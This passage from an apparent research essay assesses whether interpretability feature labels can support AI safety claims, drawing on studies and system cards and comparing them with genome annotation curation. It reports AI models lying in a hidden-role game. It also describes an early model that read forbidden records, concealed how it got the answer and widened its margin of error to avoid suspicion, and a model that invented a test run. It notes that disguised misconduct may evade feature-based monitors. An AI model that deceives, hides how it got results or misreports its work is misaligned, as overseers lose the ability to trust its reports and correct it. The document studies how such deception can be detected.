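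Developers rarely know p or c, but they can measure the miss rate directly by running the same search on known lies by the same model. A search that misses 5 percent of lies would catch all 60 lies in a test only 4.6 percent of the time, so catching all 60 is good evidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent, but only for lies like those tested.

### Deception features that stayed silent

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran a rough version of this test with public dictionaries. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side. They gave each model a made-up record of the first rounds, told it that it was the secret leader, and had it answer other players who demanded to know its allegiance. All 38 models lied at least once.

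They then looked at features in Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries while a model lied. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the examples. Only one of the features they expected to see was reliably active, and its label was about secrecy in interactions, so a keyword search for "deception" would have missed it.

The labels may be wrong, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge, or they may accurately describe something other than lying in the game. A feature for deception and betrayal could respond to stories about traitors but not to a lie such as "I am a Snail" (the name of a team in one version of the game), which doesn't mention betrayal. Another of the silent features was labelled "misinformation in news contexts", and such a feature is unlikely to be active in a party game.

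Steering, which means turning a feature up or down while the model writes, didn't work either. DeLeeuw and colleagues steered deception features in Llama 3.3 70B, using a dictionary from the company Goodfire. The model kept lying at both extremes, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

The study is small, with some models playing only twice, and DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report how often each feature was active. They had more success with 149 prompts about insider trading, where the overall pattern of feature activity separated responses that made the trade from refusals. But the most useful features concerned securities regulation and trade execution, so the pattern may reflect the subject of the prompts and responses rather than whether the model was being dishonest.

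### The coffee feature and the coffin

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) ran a broader test of public dictionaries in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the public Llama Scope dictionaries, accessed through Neuronpedia, to try to replicate Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet, a private model. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels.

The basic results held up. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Turning it up changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

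Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". With the feature turned down, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" when given a sentence about a funeral. Two other features with the same label, in layers 6 and 19, behaved differently. A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on 97 percent of all tokens.

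They also tested five coffee-related features in layer 18, using ten words or phrases chosen to fit each label. The matching feature was the most active for only two of the five sets. The labels differed in wording, but a user could not have relied on them to choose between the features.

The effect of steering depended heavily on the feature, the layer and the strength. A feature for the effects of coffee on health made the model write about coffee at strength 5, about tea at strength 6 and in broken grammar at strength 8. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis only at strength 2. The soccer answer could be due to chance, because the published comparison shows only one text for each strength and the model's words were chosen partly at random.

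Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the study gives no error rate. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to worry anyone who wants to use these tools for safety. That is fair for a claim that rests on a single feature, but the failures matter less for a claim that rests on many features and a test against known lies. Both studies have already entered the policy debate. *Position* (2026) cites them and argues that tests of behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that governance now requires.

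### Public and private dictionaries in safety assessments

In April 2026, Anthropic made a claim much like the one about deception features in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety tests. An early version of the model had been told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It ran a search that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it without disclosing how it had found it. It also widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic writes that at the moment of the search, "no concerning features were active, suggesting that this was genuinely accidental".

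This is better supported than a keyword search alone would be, because features associated with cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. The dictionary could evidently detect some misconduct in that transcript. It might still have missed a deliberate search disguised as an accident, since planning a trick and exploiting a leaked answer may involve different features.

Anthropic also avoided relying on labels alone when it monitored the model's training. It used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for concepts such as deception, then discarded cases where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.

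The model version is a weaker point. Anthropic trained the dictionary on one snapshot of the model and ran its analyses on several early versions, not the final one. It also found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training. A label didn't always predict what a feature would do. Strongly turning up a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model refuse to search for passwords and other credentials, because the feature apparently also represented the idea that such code is bad.

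By September, the corresponding analysis in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 used a natural language autoencoder, which describes each activation in words without a fixed list of labelled features. One description indicated that the model had invented a test run, and the transcript confirmed this because the session had no tools for running code. Most activation descriptions can't be checked against a transcript in this way.

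The table compares the tools in four assessments.

| Assessment | Model | Tools | Source of the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLeeuw and colleagues, September 2025 | Gemma and Llama | Labelled features | Public, from Google and Goodfire |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Features and other interpretability tools | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Features, steering and written descriptions of activations | Anthropic |
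| Anthropic, September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Written descriptions of activations | Anthropic |

Claude's weights are private, so a wrong label on Neuronpedia can't directly affect Anthropic's system cards. But outsiders also can't inspect Anthropic's dictionaries for errors. When Bloom's GPT-2 code had a bug, a reader found it within a day because the code was public.

Private tools can also share causes of error. In the September analysis, an investigator built on Claude read the descriptions and Claude grouped its findings before people reviewed them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier assessment, warns that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. Similarly, Anthropic treats a single tool's repeated mention of a concept at several points in a text as solid evidence that the concept is present, but the tool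 could be making the same mistake each time.

### What curators changed in ten genomes

Of the several ways genomics has tried to make shared annotations more reliable, the most thorough is to have experts check a small part of the collection. Swiss-Prot's low error rate suggests this works. *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such checking changes.

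BioCyc is a collection of databases on the genes and metabolism of microbes and a few other organisms. Its databases start from RefSeq's annotations and fall into three tiers. Tier 1 databases have had at least a person-year of curation, Tier 2 between a month and a year, and Tier 3 none. Caspi and colleagues compared protein names before and after curation in ten Tier 2 databases, each for one bacterial genome. Curators had changed 6,753 of 26,126 names, or 26 percent.

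Many of these changes only affected style, so curators read 1,907 of the changed names and judged whether the stated function had changed. From this sample, Caspi and colleagues estimate that the stated function changed for an average of 13 percent of each genome's proteins. The share ranged from 5 percent in a *Streptococcus* genome that another laboratory had already curated to 23 percent in *Staphylococcus aureus*.

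The 13 percent is not an error rate, because it includes several kinds of change:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown to known | Hypothetical protein | Peptide pheromone SHP1518 |
| One function to another | Laminin-binding surface protein | Zinc-binding lipoprotein |
| General to specific | MFS transporter | Nicotinamide transporter |
| Specific to general | Malonate permease | Putative transporter |

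Caspi and colleagues calculate that a biologist who picks ten genes has a 77 percent chance of including a misannotated one. They count every functional change as the correction of an error, although "MFS transporter", the name of a large protein family, was vague but not wrong. They acknowledge that they measured changes rather than the gain in accuracy. They work on BioCyc themselves, though an earlier study found that curators at such databases made mistakes in only about 1.5 percent of cases.

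Curating one genome takes between two weeks and three person-months. The slowest example, *Lactiplantibacillus plantarum*, has 3,014 proteins. At that pace, checking a dictionary of 16,000 features would take about 16 person-months, and checking one of 262,000 would take about 22 person-years. Checking the 500 features that matter most for a safety claim would take about two weeks. The comparison is rough because curators read published experiments about proteins, whereas there are usually none about a feature, so someone must test it.

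### Recording what supports a label

BioCyc's curators also attach an evidence code to each function they confirm, with a citation. One code means that someone tested the purified protein, and another means that a mutant could no longer carry out the reaction. Jones and colleagues used such codes to compare types of evidence, and estimated much higher error rates for annotations based on similarity than for others. Adding a code takes little time once a curator has read the paper. But Pop and colleagues report that many users ignore or misunderstand this information, and that databases can't easily verify what submitters enter.

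Feature labels could have a similar set of codes:

| Evidence for the label | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Texts with the strongest activations | The feature is active on texts like these |
| Texts from the full range of activations | The label also covers weaker uses |
| Similar texts on which the feature is silent | The label is not too broad |
| Turning the feature up or switching it off | The feature has the expected effect on the output |

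The coffee label in layer 29 would probably have failed a test on "coffin". The effect on the output needs its own code, because a label written from texts doesn't reliably predict that effect.

A confidence score would help users decide which labels to check first, and it takes almost no space to store. Interpretability is ahead of genomics in keeping these scores. Neuronpedia stores many explanation scores, while sequence databases usually discard theirs. But a score of 0.84 doesn't mean a label has an 84 percent chance of being right, and some scoring tests reveal the answer. To turn scores into probabilities, someone would have to check a random sample of labels at each score and count how many are right.

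Provenance records need to identify exact versions. Pop and colleagues want databases to record which data contributed to each inference, so that curators can withdraw the inference if the data turn out to be wrong. This is feasible for a label written from 40 stored excerpts but much harder for one from a trained explainer, because measuring how much each training example influenced an output is still an open problem.

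### Leaving a label blank

Genome databases label a protein "hypothetical" when nothing is known about its function. This label is more useful than a wrong guess because it shows biologists where work remains, but using it instead of guessing also means losing some guesses that would have been right.

Allowing the label "unknown" in a dictionary could make the opening claim much safer. Suppose half the wrong labels in the example become "unknown", so each of the three deception features has a 25 percent chance of being labeled wrongly and a 25 percent chance of being labeled "unknown". If investigators look into every active feature labeled "unknown", they miss all three deception features only when all three labels are wrong. The probability of missing all three falls from 12.5 to 1.6 percent if the errors are independent, and from 50 to at most 25 percent if they share a cause.

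In the dictionary that Meng and colleagues audited, 77.5 percent of the sampled features had no coherent pattern. If that holds for the features active in a typical transcript, there would be too many unknown features for investigators to look into more than a few. A report could at least state how many there were.

### Correcting labels and telling their users

BioCyc's curators can correct their copy of a RefSeq annotation without asking anyone, but this doesn't correct RefSeq. GenBank can overrule submitters about bacterial species names because it can check the names against type strains. Feature labels have no comparable reference, so it would be better to show a correction beside the old label than to overwrite it.

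Notifying everyone who has used a faulty artifact is even harder. Pop and colleagues know of no practical attempt to record which studies used which version of a dataset. A dated list of corrections is an easy partial solution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has one at the front, which includes a correction to the model's name on several figures, made two days after publication. Readers who saved the first version won't see the correction unless they open the current one.

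The main interpretability platforms already have parts of these remedies. Hugging Face, where Google, Bloom and many others publish their dictionaries, keeps the history of every file.

| Remedy | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence codes | Neuronpedia names the labelling method and model | A standard code for the type of evidence |
| Curated tier | Neuronpedia has some labels written by people | A reviewed set of labels |
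| Stored confidence | Neuronpedia stores scores for many labels | The score of a rule that ignores the label, for comparison |
| Versioned provenance | Hugging Face identifies each version of a file; SAELens loads a dictionary's settings with its weights | A link from each label to the exact dictionary and code behind it |
| "Unknown" label | Neuronpedia can leave a feature unlabelled | A way to show that someone looked and found no pattern |
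| Third-party correction | Hugging Face users can propose changes, which the owner may accept; Neuronpedia can show several labels for one feature | A mark for disputed labels |
| Notices to users | SAELens publishes release notes; Hugging Face lists derived models if their makers declare the source | A warning when someone loads a dictionary with a known fault |

The loading warning would be one of the easiest to add. Python's package installer already warns people who choose a release that its maintainers have withdrawn. SAELens could similarly warn anyone who loads Bloom's dictionaries, including people who never open the original announcement.

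With better records, the developer could make a claim that a reader could check, such as this one with invented figures: "We used 80 features from version 7 of the dictionary that distinguish this model's lies from its honest answers. They flagged 57 of 60 known lies. None was active during the task, but 14 features of unknown meaning were."

### Why not simply make new labels?

A sceptic could object that feature labels are too cheap to justify this much care. Labelling a million features cost about 200 dollars in 2024, and labelling models have improved since. Biologists curate protein annotations because experiments are expensive and a protein's function stays the same for decades. A feature dictionary may be useful for only a few years. Anthropic's published analyses moved from labelled features to written descriptions within five months, so curated labels for the old dictionary would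 have lost much of their value.

This is a good argument against curating whole dictionaries. New labels remove many isolated mistakes, but not errors with a shared cause that is still present. In the example with three features, relabelling with the same model leaves the chance of missing them all at up to 50 percent. Adding labels from a second model with unrelated errors and searching both sets would lower it to 25 percent. Even that doesn't help if both models get the same misleading texts. If nearly all the strongest examples for the "coff" feature are about coffee, any labelling model will probably write "coffee". A new label also can't fill the gaps in a feature that has absorption.

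Developers also need a way to tell whether new labels are better than the old ones. A few hundred carefully checked features would provide a test set for every later batch of labels for as long as people use the dictionary, which can be longer than expected. Chen was still studying Bloom's 2024 dictionaries in October 2026.

Relabeling features doesn't update the papers that relied on the old labels. If a paper reports that no deception feature was active and Neuronpedia later relabels the dictionary, the same search for deception features may return different ones. A reader could then repeat the original search only if the site had kept the old labels or the paper had listed the feature numbers.
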